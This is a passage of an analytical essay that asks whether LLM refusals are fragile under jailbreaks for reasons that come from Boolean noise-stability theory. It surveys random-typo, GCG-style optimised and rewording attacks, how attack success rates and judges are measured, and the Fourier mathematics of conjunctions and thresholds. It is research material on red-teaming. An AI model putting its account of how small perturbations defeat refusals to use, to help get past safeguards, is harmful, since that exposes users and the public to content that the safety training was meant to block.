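# Noise stability and the fragility of refusals under jailbreaks

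## Refusals, jailbreaks and the argument that links them to noise

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chat assistants on these models, and the assistants decline some requests. For example, an assistant asked for a bomb recipe normally responds with a short apology, which researchers call a refusal. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful prompt that makes a model comply where it would have refused. Some jailbreaks take great ingenuity, but others consist of a few mistyped letters, and it is not obvious why such a small change should matter when the model can plainly still interpret the request.

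One possible explanation comes from the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, which studies functions whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no values. Its theory of noise stability describes how often the output changes when some of the inputs are flipped at random. If a refusal depends on many conditions holding at once, breaking any one of them might undo it. Refusals would then be fragile because of the kind of function they are, and better training would only partly fix this.

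### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model language but not what to decline, which it learns afterwards in post-training. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then underwent substantial post-training aimed at producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. That document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), sets out the values Anthropic intends the model to have and describes its own role in training as crucial.

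OpenAI has published more detail about its training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) outline how the company trained its reasoning models o1 and o3. In a supervised stage, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and have a model reason about the policy before answering. They use a second model to help filter out unsafe answers. They then train on the prompt without the policy, paired with the remaining reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy when it isn't in the prompt. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards answers according to whether the model refused correctly. This training produces what Yuan and colleagues call a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's apparent intent.

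They consider this boundary brittle. In their example, two prompts asked o3 for the same electrical figures for remotely igniting a firework composition. o3 answered in full when the wording read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it made the purpose slightly plainer.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a cautious, high-level answer can score well. "Refuse or comply" is a simplification for models trained this way, since a change of wording may alter how much detail the model gives without switching it between refusal and compliance. The argument about noise still relies on this simplification because its theorems are about functions with two possible outputs.

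### Three kinds of change to a prompt

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formally define a jailbreak. The attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P). The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. The test compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have disguised the request. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, but for the question of noise, how the change to the prompt comes about matters most.

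A jailbreak may come about by chance. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited, inserted or deleted characters at random positions in a prompt, or added a random string before, after or inside it. The number of characters changed or added was 5% of the prompt's length, or ten for a 200-character prompt. Shuffling letters is another random change of this kind. An attacker who relies on such changes needs no skill and no feedback from the model.

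An optimised change comes from a search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, adds a string to the prompt and repeatedly replaces its tokens to make an affirmative reply more likely. The resulting string often looks like gibberish, but it is not random, because the search has used signals such as gradients or token probabilities to fit it to a particular model's weaknesses.

Rewording changes how a request is phrased but not what it asks for. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took prompts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and perturbed each one 25 times, for example by assigning the model a role or by putting the request as a hypothetical. Some of these variants also changed the request itself to some degree, by asking for a more abstract or more limited answer, which a sensible policy might permit.

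These kinds of attack overlap. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies, so it combines rewording with search. An attacker who sends thousands of random variants and keeps whichever works is also selecting, but each variant is drawn independently, which makes random attacks theoretically tractable. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models random attacks statistically and excludes GCG and PAIR because they proceed step by step.

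### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains compliance within a stated number of tries. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a request that succeeds on the fortieth try counts as much as one that succeeds on the first.

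So the chance of a successful jailbreak depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, this gives 1% with one try, 22% with 25 tries and 98% with 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, identified by Chouldechova and colleagues, that used 392 sampled responses per request for its own method and one for GCG, then reported that its own method was more effective.

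Two sets of requests can have the same average success rate on a single try but different rates over repeated tries. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal, about 22 will succeed at least once in 25 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the single-try rate is still 1%, but only that one succeeds in 25 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in Llama 2, an older open model. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, left the single-try rate mostly flat but raised the best-of-49 rate, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

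As the temperature result shows, chance can enter through the model's sampling as well as through the prompt, and the same prompt may draw a refusal once and compliance the next time. Biroli keeps the two apart by giving the attacker N random changes to the prompt and M completions of each. Write p(b,a) for the probability that prompt b under change a yields an unsafe completion. The success rate is then the average over prompts b of

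1 − [average over changes a of (1 − p(b,a))^M]^N.

To isolate the effect of noise in the prompt, researchers have to remove the randomness in sampling. Vega and colleagues did this in their main experiments by making the model always output its most likely next token. The unaltered prompt then always produces the same answer, so any different answer must come from the altered characters.

Experiments produce far too many responses for people to read, so another language model, the judge, usually decides whether each response complies. It returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate. For a single try, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success probability, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes.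 In their worked example, two systems both comply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

More tries per request make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals as successful jailbreaks, independently on each try, then with 25 tries it would report success on about 40% of requests, even if the model refused every time.

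*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against human labels and found them close to chance on the outputs of attacks. In one comparison, a random attack with many tries looked like the strongest, but it became the weakest after a correction for false positives. The labelled sample was hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that make up most attack output. The result therefore does not mean that judges perform at chance in ordinary use. Still, in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same two models.

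Random attacks are the most exposed to this error because they rely on repeated tries. Vega and colleagues guarded against it by counting a request as broken only if more than a set share of its 25 outputs looked compliant. They used human ratings of 1,220 outputs to help choose that share. Developers have begun to state the number of tries. Anthropic reports success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

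### Refusal as a function of features

To apply the mathematics, we must write refusal as a function that takes a prompt's features and returns "refuse" or "comply". A feature is a yes-or-no property of the prompt or of the model's internal state, with the value +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent.

| Prompt | Asks how to make something | Names a dangerous thing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
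| Who invented bread? | −1 | −1 | comply |
| How do I make bread? | +1 | −1 | comply |
| Who invented dynamite? | −1 | +1 | comply |
| How do I make dynamite? | +1 | +1 | refuse |

A refusal requires both "how to make" and the dangerous noun. This function is a conjunction (a logical AND), so flipping either feature in the last row removes the refusal.

Actual models have often been cruder than the table. XSTest, a test of whether models refuse safe requests, traced many such refusals to "lexical overfitting", which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) explains as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. Such a model might refuse the question about who invented dynamite. Its refusal function would then depend on the noun alone, so noise in the rest of the sentence would not affect it.

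### The argument

Suppose refusal needs ten features instead of two, such as a dangerous object, a request for instructions, enough practical detail and a real rather than fictional setting. If any one of the ten is missing, the model complies.

1. A conjunction of many features triggers refusal.
2. Such a function has high degree, which means roughly that its formula contains a term in which many inputs act jointly.
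3. Functions of high degree are noise sensitive: flipping each input with a small probability often changes the output.
4. Jailbreaks act on a prompt as noise does.

Therefore refusals are inherently fragile.

Whether refusals are "inherently" fragile determines what could fix them. Training on the safety of the output can fix the brittleness that Yuan and colleagues describe, but if fragility follows from the form of the refusal function, the only fix is to use a different function.

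The evidence on Premise 1 comes from interpretability experiments, in which researchers strengthen or suppress features inside trained models and check whether the models still refuse. The findings so far differ. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a model's internal activity governed refusal across a range of open chat models. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) concluded that a distributed set of features carries refusal, because restoring any single suppressed feature rarely brought it back. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), making a jailbroken model refuse again took about six internal changes on average. These results may be compatible, since a single direction could carry the result of a calculation with many features as inputs. But none of them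 shows that the calculation is an AND.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical claims, so a proof or a counterexample can settle them, but a test on a chatbot can't. Experiments and learning theory can help determine whether transformers, the type of network behind these models, tend to learn noise-sensitive functions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) describes the opposite bias, towards functions of low average sensitivity, where few single flips in the input change the output. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity fails to capture how simple language models are in practice. Neither paper is about refusals, so applying their results here requires a further inference.

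Measurements of attacks bear on premise 4, which fits the three kinds of change to different degrees. In the theory, noise flips each input independently with the same small probability, regardless of what the input does. Random typos come close to this for characters, but not necessarily for features, because a misspelt "dynamite" may leave the dangerous-noun feature intact or remove it together with several others. An optimised string only looks like noise, since a search chose it for its effect. Rewording tends to change many features at once. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and found varied, non-linear structure behind the successful ones, which makes it harder to treat jailbreaks as one uniform disturbance.

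No published work appears to make this whole argument about refusals. Its parts come from Boolean function analysis, interpretability research and jailbreak testing. The closest earlier statement is about deep networks in general. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports, with a partial proof, that adversarial changes mainly affect "high-order interactions", in which the joint effect of two inputs depends on many others. This is close to premises 2 and 3, although the paper's interaction order is not the same as Fourier degree.

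Some rival explanations of jailbreaks don't use Boolean noise. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat the prompt as a point in a continuous space and study directions that leave the model's assessment of harm unchanged while pushing it from refusing towards answering. Under their assumptions, removing every such direction competes with preserving the mechanisms that support harmless answers, so they also treat the weakness as structural, but for a different reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that safety behaviour in some models was concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply. If refusals fail at those tokens, the number of features in the prompt may have little to do with why they fail.

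## Noise stability and Fourier degree

The argument has two mathematical premises: a conjunction of many features has high degree, and functions of high degree are noise sensitive. The first is true for a fixed list of features, but the second is false as stated.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), the standard textbook, introduces noise stability with an election. Each voter picks one of two candidates at random, some votes are then misrecorded, and we calculate how often this changes the winner. If we replace the votes with features and the winner with "refuse" or "comply", the same calculation gives the chance that noise changes a model's answer.

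### Writing a function as a sum of products

A refusal function assigns +1 (refuse) or −1 (comply) to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n features x₁, …, xₙ, which also take the values +1 and −1. Every such function equals exactly one polynomial in which no feature is squared or raised to a higher power, called its Fourier expansion. Higher powers are unnecessary because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1.

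In the dynamite example, let x₁ be "asks how to make something" and x₂ be "names a dangerous thing". The expression

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2

equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A conjunction should return +1 and −1 in those cases, so double the expression and subtract 1:

AND(x₁, x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

"How do I make bread?" has x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, which gives −½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, or "comply". For a more complicated function, write one expression of this kind for each combination of features, multiply it by the function's output for that combination, and add up the results. (O'Donnell uses −1 for "true", so some signs differ in the book's version of this example.)

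The number in front of each product is a Fourier coefficient. It is the average of the output times the product over all combinations of features, so it measures how well the product predicts the output. The product x₁x₂ has the same sign as the output for three of the four prompts and the opposite sign for "Who invented bread?", so its coefficient is (3 − 1)/4 = ½. This average counts every combination equally, which is a strong assumption for refusals because few real prompts mention explosives.

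Any two different products are uncorrelated under the same average. If we square the expansion and average it, the cross terms vanish and only the squared coefficients remain. The square of a ±1 output is always 1, so the squared coefficients of a refusal function sum to 1. This is Parseval's theorem, and it lets us treat each squared coefficient as a share of the total.

The Fourier weight at degree k, written W(k), is the sum of the squared coefficients on products of exactly k inputs. The two-feature AND has weight ¼ at degree 0 (the constant term), ½ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 2. The weight at degree 0 is the square of the average output, so a function that nearly always gives the same answer has nearly all its weight there.

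A function's degree is the number of variables in the largest product that has a nonzero coefficient in its expansion. This AND has degree 2. The coefficient can be very small, so a function can have high degree and almost no weight at that degree.

Average sensitivity, also called total influence, is the expected number of single inputs whose flip changes the output. For "How do I make dynamite?", flipping either feature undoes the refusal. One flip changes the output for "How do I make bread?", one does for "Who invented dynamite?", and none does for "Who invented bread?". The average is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1. The Fourier weights give the same number:

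average sensitivity = 1 × W(1) + 2 × W(2) + … + n × W(n).

To see why, we can flip a single input xᵢ. Only the products containing xᵢ change sign, so half the difference between the old and new outputs is the sum of those terms. This half-difference is ±1 if the output changed and 0 if it didn't, so its average square is the probability of a change. By Parseval's theorem, this probability equals the sum of the squared coefficients on products containing xᵢ. Adding these probabilities over all the inputs counts the squared coefficient of each product of k inputs k times.

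### Adding noise

Noise flips each input xᵢ independently with probability δ, where δ is at most ½, to give a noisy copy y. The average value of yᵢ is (1 − δ)xᵢ − δxᵢ = ρxᵢ, where ρ = 1 − 2δ. Because the flips are independent, noise multiplies a product of k inputs by ρ^k on average. With 5% noise, this factor is 0.9 for one input, 0.81 for two and 0.35 for ten.

The noise operator replaces a function's output at x by its average output over noisy copies of x. In the Fourier expansion, this simply multiplies each product of k inputs by ρ^k. With 5% noise, the two-feature AND becomes

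−0.5 + 0.45x₁ + 0.45x₂ + 0.405x₁x₂.

For "How do I make dynamite?" this equals 0.805, which corresponds to a 0.95² = 90.25% chance of refusal, the chance that both features survive the noise.

Noise stability is the average of f(x) × f(y) when x is a random input and y is its noisy copy. Since noise scales each product by ρ^k and different products are uncorrelated,

noise stability = W(0) + ρW(1) + ρ²W(2) + … + ρⁿW(n).

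For a ±1-valued function, f(x) × f(y) is +1 when the two outputs agree and −1 when they differ. Noise sensitivity, the probability that they differ, is therefore

noise sensitivity = ½ × (1 − noise stability).

The two-feature AND has stability 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 0.9025 at 5% noise, so its noise sensitivity is about 4.9%.

Some papers define the noise rate differently. Garban (2011), in *Oded Schramm's Contributions to Noise Sensitivity*, replaces each input with a fresh coin toss with probability ε. Half of these tosses return the old value, so the probability δ that an input flips is ε/2, and 10% noise in Garban's survey is 5% noise here.

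### Low degree guarantees stability

For any ±1-valued function,

noise sensitivity ≤ δ × average sensitivity ≤ δ × degree.

The proof takes a few lines. For a product of k inputs, 1 − (1 − 2δ)^k is at most 2δk, because the chance that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The weights sum to 1, so

noise sensitivity = ½ × the sum over k of (1 − ρ^k) × W(k)
≤ ½ × the sum over k of 2δk × W(k)
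= δ × average sensitivity.

Average sensitivity is the average of k, using the Fourier weights as probabilities. It can't exceed the degree, because the weights are zero for every k above the degree.

For very small δ, the bound from average sensitivity is almost exact. O'Donnell shows that noise sensitivity starts at zero and initially rises with δ at a rate equal to the average sensitivity, because such weak noise rarely flips more than one input. As δ grows, noise more often flips several inputs, whose effects can cancel out, so the true value falls below the bound.

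A refusal function of degree 2 thus changes its output at most 10% of the time under 5% noise, even if it has thousands of inputs. But the theorem works in one direction only. For degree 10 it gives an upper limit of 50%, with no lower limit, and the actual figure can be far smaller, as these examples with δ = 0.05 show:

| Function | Degree | Average sensitivity | δ × average sensitivity | Noise sensitivity |
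|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single input | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| AND of two inputs | 2 | 1 | 5% | 4.9% |
| Majority of 101 inputs | 101 | 8.0 | 40% | 14% |
| Parity of ten inputs | 10 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| AND of ten inputs | 10 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.08% |

Parity is the product of all its inputs, so flipping any one of them changes the output. All its weight lies at degree 10, and its noise sensitivity is ½ × (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The AND of ten inputs also includes the product of all ten, but with a coefficient of only 1/512, which puts less than a thousandth of a percent of its weight at degree 10. Both functions have degree 10, yet noise changes the parity's output about 400 times as often as the AND's, mainly because the AND returns "comply" for 1,023 of its 1,024 inputs.

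High degree therefore guarantees nothing about how a function behaves on average under random noise. This does not cover an attacker who chooses which inputs to flip. Functions that refuse exactly half the time do have a lower limit on noise sensitivity, whatever their degree. They have no weight at degree 0, so their stability is at most ρ and their noise sensitivity is at least δ. O'Donnell shows that the only functions that reach this limit are those equal to a single input or its negation.

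Majority is an intermediate case. With an odd number of voters, its degree equals that number, but most of its Fourier weight is at much lower degrees. The formula in Garban's survey puts about 64% of the weight at degree 1, 11% at degree 3 and 5% at degree 5 when there are many voters. As the number of voters grows, noise sensitivity approaches (1/π) × arccos(1 − 2δ), which is 14.4% for δ = 0.05. For small δ, this limit is roughly (2/π)√δ.

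*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains the square root intuitively. The vote margin follows a bell curve, and noise typically moves it by an amount proportional to √δ, so the winner changes only if the original result was about that close. Peres extended this to every threshold function, proving that noise sensitivity is at most a constant times √δ, with the same constant for any number of inputs. A refusal function that weighs hundreds of features could therefore have very high degree and still be fairly stable.

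### When high degree does mean fragility

A modified version of the premise about noise is true, if we replace high degree with a large amount of weight at high degree. Suppose that a function's noise stability is at least (1 − η) times its total weight. Choose a degree T and call the weight at degree T or above the tail. Noise multiplies the tail by at most ρ^T and the rest by at most 1, so

noise stability ≤ (total weight − tail) + ρ^T × tail.

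Rearranging gives

tail ≤ η/(1 − ρ^T) × total weight.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proves this bound for real-valued functions, and the same proof works for ±1 inputs. For example, if 5% noise changes a refusal function's output 1% of the time, its stability is 0.98 and η is 0.02, so at most 3.1% of its Fourier weight is at degree 10 or above.

We can also fix the tail we are willing to accept and solve for the degree. To keep the tail below a share ε of the total, where ε is larger than η, it is enough that T is at least log(1 − η/ε)/log ρ. With the same function and ε = 5%, this comes to 4.85, so at most 5% of the weight lies at degree 5 or above. (The paper's main text has the sign of this logarithm reversed, but its appendix has it right.)

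Conversely, the bound implies that a ±1-valued function must be fragile if enough of its Fourier weight lies at high degree. If a share w of its weight lies at degree T or above, its noise sensitivity is at least ½ × (1 − ρ^T) × w. With half the weight at degree 10 or above, 5% noise changes the output at least 16% of the time. Defending the premise would require showing that refusal functions have this much weight at high degree, and counting the features in a conjunction doesn't show that.

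Itai Benjamini, Gil Kalai and Oded Schramm introduced noise sensitivity as a general concept. Their definition describes an extreme form of it, for a sequence of functions with more and more inputs, such as the parities of 10, 100 and 1,000 features. As Garban explains, the sequence is noise sensitive if, at every fixed noise level above zero, the covariance between the original and noisy outputs tends to zero. In the limit, the noisy input then gives no information about the original output. The three researchers found that this happens exactly when the weight at each fixed positive degree, W(1), W(2) and so on, tends to zero.

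By the same formula as before, the covariance is ρW(1) + ρ²W(2) + …, the noise stability without its degree-0 term. None of these terms is negative, so if the sum tends to zero, each term does too. Conversely, if the weights at degrees 1 to k tend to zero, so do their terms, and the rest of the sum is at most ρ^k, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough k.

Parity meets this condition because all its weight moves to higher degrees as the number of inputs grows. Percolation, the study of random connections in a grid, provides a less artificial example. Each cell is open or closed with equal probability, and the function's output is whether an open path crosses the grid from left to right. According to Garban, on a grid about n cells wide most of the weight lies around degree n^(3/4), which is about 1,000 for a grid 10,000 cells wide. Majority fails the condition because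 it keeps most of its weight at degree 1. It is noise stable, meaning that the chance of a changed output falls to zero as the noise level does, uniformly over all numbers of voters.

Garban points out that, under these definitions, a sequence of functions automatically counts as noise sensitive if its outputs become almost constant, since there is then hardly any covariance to lose. An AND of more and more features is noise sensitive for this reason, but it is also noise stable, because noise almost never changes its output. The fact that large conjunctions are noise sensitive in this technical sense is therefore not evidence about whether refusals are fragile.

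### Degree depends on the choice of features

All of these calculations start from a list of inputs, but a prompt has no single natural list. We could use its characters, its tokens or the features a model computes from them. The same refusal function may have a different degree in each case.

A function's degree depends on how the function is represented. For example, O'Donnell (2012), in lecture notes also called *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, observes that the parity of k inputs has Fourier degree k but has degree 1 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because there it is just the sum of the inputs. Something similar can happen inside a model. Let x₁, …, x₁₀ be yes-or-no properties of ten tokens, coded as ±1, and suppose the model refuses according to their parity. The refusal function has degree 10 in terms of these properties, but if the model has an internal feature z equal to x₁x₂…x₁₀,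 the function is simply z, which has degree 1.

A change of features can also raise the degree. If the new features are z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁x₂, the function x₂ becomes z₁z₂, so its degree rises from 1 to 2.

Rewriting the function in this way doesn't make the model more robust. With 5% noise in the tokens, z flips 33% of the time, and so does the answer. The theorem's bound changes from 10 × 5% to 1 × 33%, because the function now has a lower degree but a noisier input. Anyone who measures the noise rate in tokens and then applies it to internal features could therefore badly underestimate how often the answer will change.

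When one token affects several features, as "dynamite" may, the features don't flip independently, so noise no longer shrinks a product of k features by a factor of ρ^k.

Whether a refusal has high degree depends partly on where in the model we look. For example, suppose a model first combines two features into a single feature for their conjunction, "asks for instructions to make something dangerous", and refuses whenever it is present. The refusal function then has degree 1 in the combined feature and degree 2 in the original two.

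Degree also depends on the distribution of inputs, as Zhao notes, because the distribution determines which products of features are uncorrelated. Suppose that in some set of prompts the two features in the dynamite example were always both present or both absent. Their product would always be +1, and the AND would reduce to either feature alone, with degree 1. O'Donnell's textbook gives a modified expansion that keeps the main formulas when features are independent but some are rarer than others. But the features of real prompts are also correlated, so any figure for the degree or weight of a model's refusal function needs to be reported with both a list of features and a distribution of prompts.

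### Real-valued activations

Features inside a model are usually activations, which can take any real value, so flipping them makes little sense. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses a version of the theory for functions of Gaussian inputs. Let X be a list of independent activations, each following a standard bell curve, and let Z be a fresh list of the same kind. The noisy copy is

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) × Z.

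Each activation in Y follows the same bell curve as the original and has correlation ρ with it. For ρ = 0.9, this means shrinking the original activation by 10% and adding noise of about 0.44 standard deviations.

When activations follow a standard normal distribution, Hermite polynomials replace the products of ±1 inputs. For a single activation x, the first few are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated, and noise again multiplies those of degree k by ρ^k. Noise stability is still the sum of ρ^k × W(k), but the sum may now have infinitely many terms. The total weight is the average of the function's squared output, which need not be 1.

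The ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its total weight is ½. The paper's formula gives a noise stability of about 0.455 at ρ = 0.9, which is 91% of the total, so η is about 0.09. The tail bound then implies that at most 14% of the ReLU's weight lies at degree 10 or above.

With ±1 inputs, a function of one input has degree at most 1, because x² is always 1. Activations can take other values, so this limit doesn't apply to them. If a model refuses whenever one particular activation is above zero, its refusal function has weight at every odd degree and therefore no finite degree, even though it depends on just one input. For a Gaussian activation, its noise stability is (2/π) × arcsin ρ, the same as for a majority of very many voters, because the margin in a large election also follows a bell curve. For ρ = 0.9, noise changes the answer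 about 14% of the time. Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, and a typo doesn't add Gaussian noise to them, so the example doesn't predict how any actual model behaves. But it shows that a refusal can be fairly sensitive to noise without depending on many features.

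## How conjunctions behave under noise

Averaged over all inputs, noise rarely changes the output of a long AND. But a jailbreak starts from a prompt that the model refuses, and on those prompts noise easily changes the output.

### All prompts and refused prompts

Take a conjunction of k features, each present with probability ½ independently of the others. All k are present with probability 2^(−k), and noise leaves them all in place with probability (1 − δ)^k. The chance that the original prompt gets a refusal and its noisy copy gets compliance is therefore

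2^(−k) × (1 − (1 − δ)^k).

The opposite change, from compliance to refusal, has the same probability, because swapping a random input with its noisy copy leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Adding the two gives

noise sensitivity = 2 × 2^(−k) × (1 − (1 − δ)^k).

The refusal flip rate is the probability that noise turns a refusal into compliance, given that the model refused the original prompt. To get it, divide the first expression by 2^(−k), the share of prompts refused:

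refusal flip rate = 1 − (1 − δ)^k.

With 5% noise, the two measures move in opposite directions as the conjunction gets longer:

| Features in the conjunction | Share of prompts refused | Noise sensitivity | Refusal flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 64% |

Noise seldom turns compliance into refusal. With ten features, it does so for about one compliant prompt in 2,500, and most of those prompts lacked only one of the ten. Noise turns equally many refusals into compliance, but compliant prompts far outnumber refused ones, so a much smaller share of them change.

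So a refusal that depends on a long conjunction is fragile because the rule requires all k features, not because of its degree, which the derivation never uses. Jailbreak tests normally start from harmful requests, so their results are closer to a refusal flip rate than to noise sensitivity.

### A rule with features to spare

Suppose instead that the model refuses if at least six of the ten features are present. This is a threshold function of degree 10, the same degree as the AND. Its coefficient on the product of all ten features is 252/1024, compared with 2/1024 for the AND, so it has almost 16,000 times as much Fourier weight at degree 10. If high degree made refusals fragile, this rule should be more fragile than the AND.

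When all ten features are present, noise has to remove at least five of them to undo the refusal. Noise of 5% undoes the refusal about 0.006% of the time, compared with 40% for the AND.

This rule is most stable when a prompt has all ten features. The flip rate is 0.5% with eight features, 4% with seven and 22% with six, where losing a single feature is usually enough to end the refusal. Most refused combinations have exactly six features, so the flip rate averages 13% over all refused prompts. With the AND, every refused prompt is borderline, because losing any one feature ends the refusal.

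The six-of-ten rule has a noise sensitivity of 10%, nearly 130 times that of the AND. Anyone who chose the rule with the lower noise sensitivity would therefore choose the AND, whose refusals break more easily.

Redundancy has a price, since the six-of-ten rule refuses 386 of the 1,024 combinations and the AND refuses one. The Small-Set Expansion Theorem in O'Donnell's textbook shows that some such price is unavoidable when features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent. If a rule of any form refuses a share α of all inputs, then

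refusal flip rate ≥ 1 − α^(δ/(1−δ)).

A rule that refuses one input in 1,024 has a flip rate of at least 31% under 5% noise, so the AND's 40% is not far from the best possible. For a rule that refuses 386 inputs in 1,024, the lower limit is only 5%. Under these assumptions, the refusals of any rule that rarely refuses are fragile, whether or not the rule is a conjunction.

### Several conjunctions joined by OR

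A safety policy covers many kinds of harm, so a more realistic rule might trigger a refusal if any of several conjunctions holds. One conjunction could describe requests for explosives, and another could describe requests for malware.

Such a rule is at most as fragile as the shortest conjunction that holds. If that conjunction has w features, the refusal survives whenever noise flips none of them, so the flip rate for that prompt is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^w. If a second conjunction also holds and shares no features with the first, noise has to break both to flip the refusal. With δ = 0.05 and ten features in each conjunction, the flip rate is at most 40% for one conjunction, 16% for two and 6% for three.

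The six-of-ten rule is an OR of 210 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing six features from ten. All 210 hold when every feature is present, but only one holds when exactly six are. The flip rate in that case is therefore close to that of a single AND of six, at 22% compared with 26%. It is slightly lower because noise sometimes adds a missing feature.

Suppose a rule refuses whenever at least one of 709 conjunctions holds, where each conjunction has ten features and no two share a feature. Mathematicians call this function "tribes", after a voting system in which a proposal passes if any one tribe supports it unanimously. The rule refuses almost exactly half of all inputs. Its degree is 7,090, but its average sensitivity is only about 7. O'Donnell proves that the average sensitivity of any OR of conjunctions is at most twice the length of the longest one, however many there are. This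 is because, when a conjunction holds, flipping a feature outside it can't undo the refusal.

With 5% noise, the tribes rule has a refusal flip rate of 24%. This is lower than the AND's 40% because some refused prompts satisfy two conjunctions and noise occasionally completes a new one. Its noise sensitivity is also 24%, since it refuses half of all inputs. As the conjunctions get longer and enough are added to keep refusals at about half, both figures approach 50%. An OR of many long conjunctions is therefore noise sensitive on average, as assumed in the original argument, although a single long conjunction is not.

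### Noise given a fixed witness

A harmful request can appear in many contexts. To model this, we can fix the features that guarantee a refusal, let the others vary at random, and then add noise. Lubetzky and Steif (2015), in *Strong Noise Sensitivity and Random Graphs*, study this for functions where adding a feature can never turn a refusal into compliance. They call a minimal set of features that guarantees the output a witness. For an AND, the only witness for refusal is the full set of features.

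Strong noise sensitivity extends the limiting definition of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm. It requires that, as the number of features grows without bound, even knowing that a particular witness was present eventually doesn't help predict whether the model refuses the noisy copy. Lubetzky and Steif prove that the strong version implies the ordinary one, but the converse is false. They consider only functions whose chance of refusal stays away from 0 and 1, which excludes a single AND that keeps getting longer.

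Tribes is strongly noise sensitive. Each witness for a refusal is a whole tribe, and if that tribe is very long, noise almost certainly breaks it. The other tribes then produce a refusal no more often than usual.

Recursive majority is less fragile under noise than an AND. It splits the features into groups of three, replaces each group with its majority value, and repeats this on the results until one value remains. With ten levels there are 59,049 features, and a witness consists of 1,024 of them, two from each of 512 groups. Noise at 5% removes about 51 features from the witness on average, yet the refusal survives 95% of the time. An AND of 1,024 features would almost never survive the same noise.

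To see why, suppose that after noise each of the two witness members in a group is still present with probability q. The third member is random, so the majority is in favour with probability

q² + 2q(1 − q) × ½ = q.

The 5% error rate therefore stays the same from the bottom level to the top. In a typical refused input, more of the groups split two to one, and small errors grow by about half at each level. So recursive majority is noise sensitive in the ordinary sense, even though any particular witness protects well.

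Refusal can also be less stable under noise than compliance. In tribes, a witness for compliance is one missing feature from each tribe. With 5% noise, a prompt with such a witness turns into a refusal only about 7% of the time, however long the tribes are, but a prompt with a witness for refusal becomes compliant almost half the time when the tribes are very long.

### Rare and correlated features

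In real text, most features relevant to refusals are rare. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, model networks with many yes-or-no features, only a few of which are present in any input. They prove that, because so few features are present at once, one layer can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. This doesn't show that refusals use such conjunctions.

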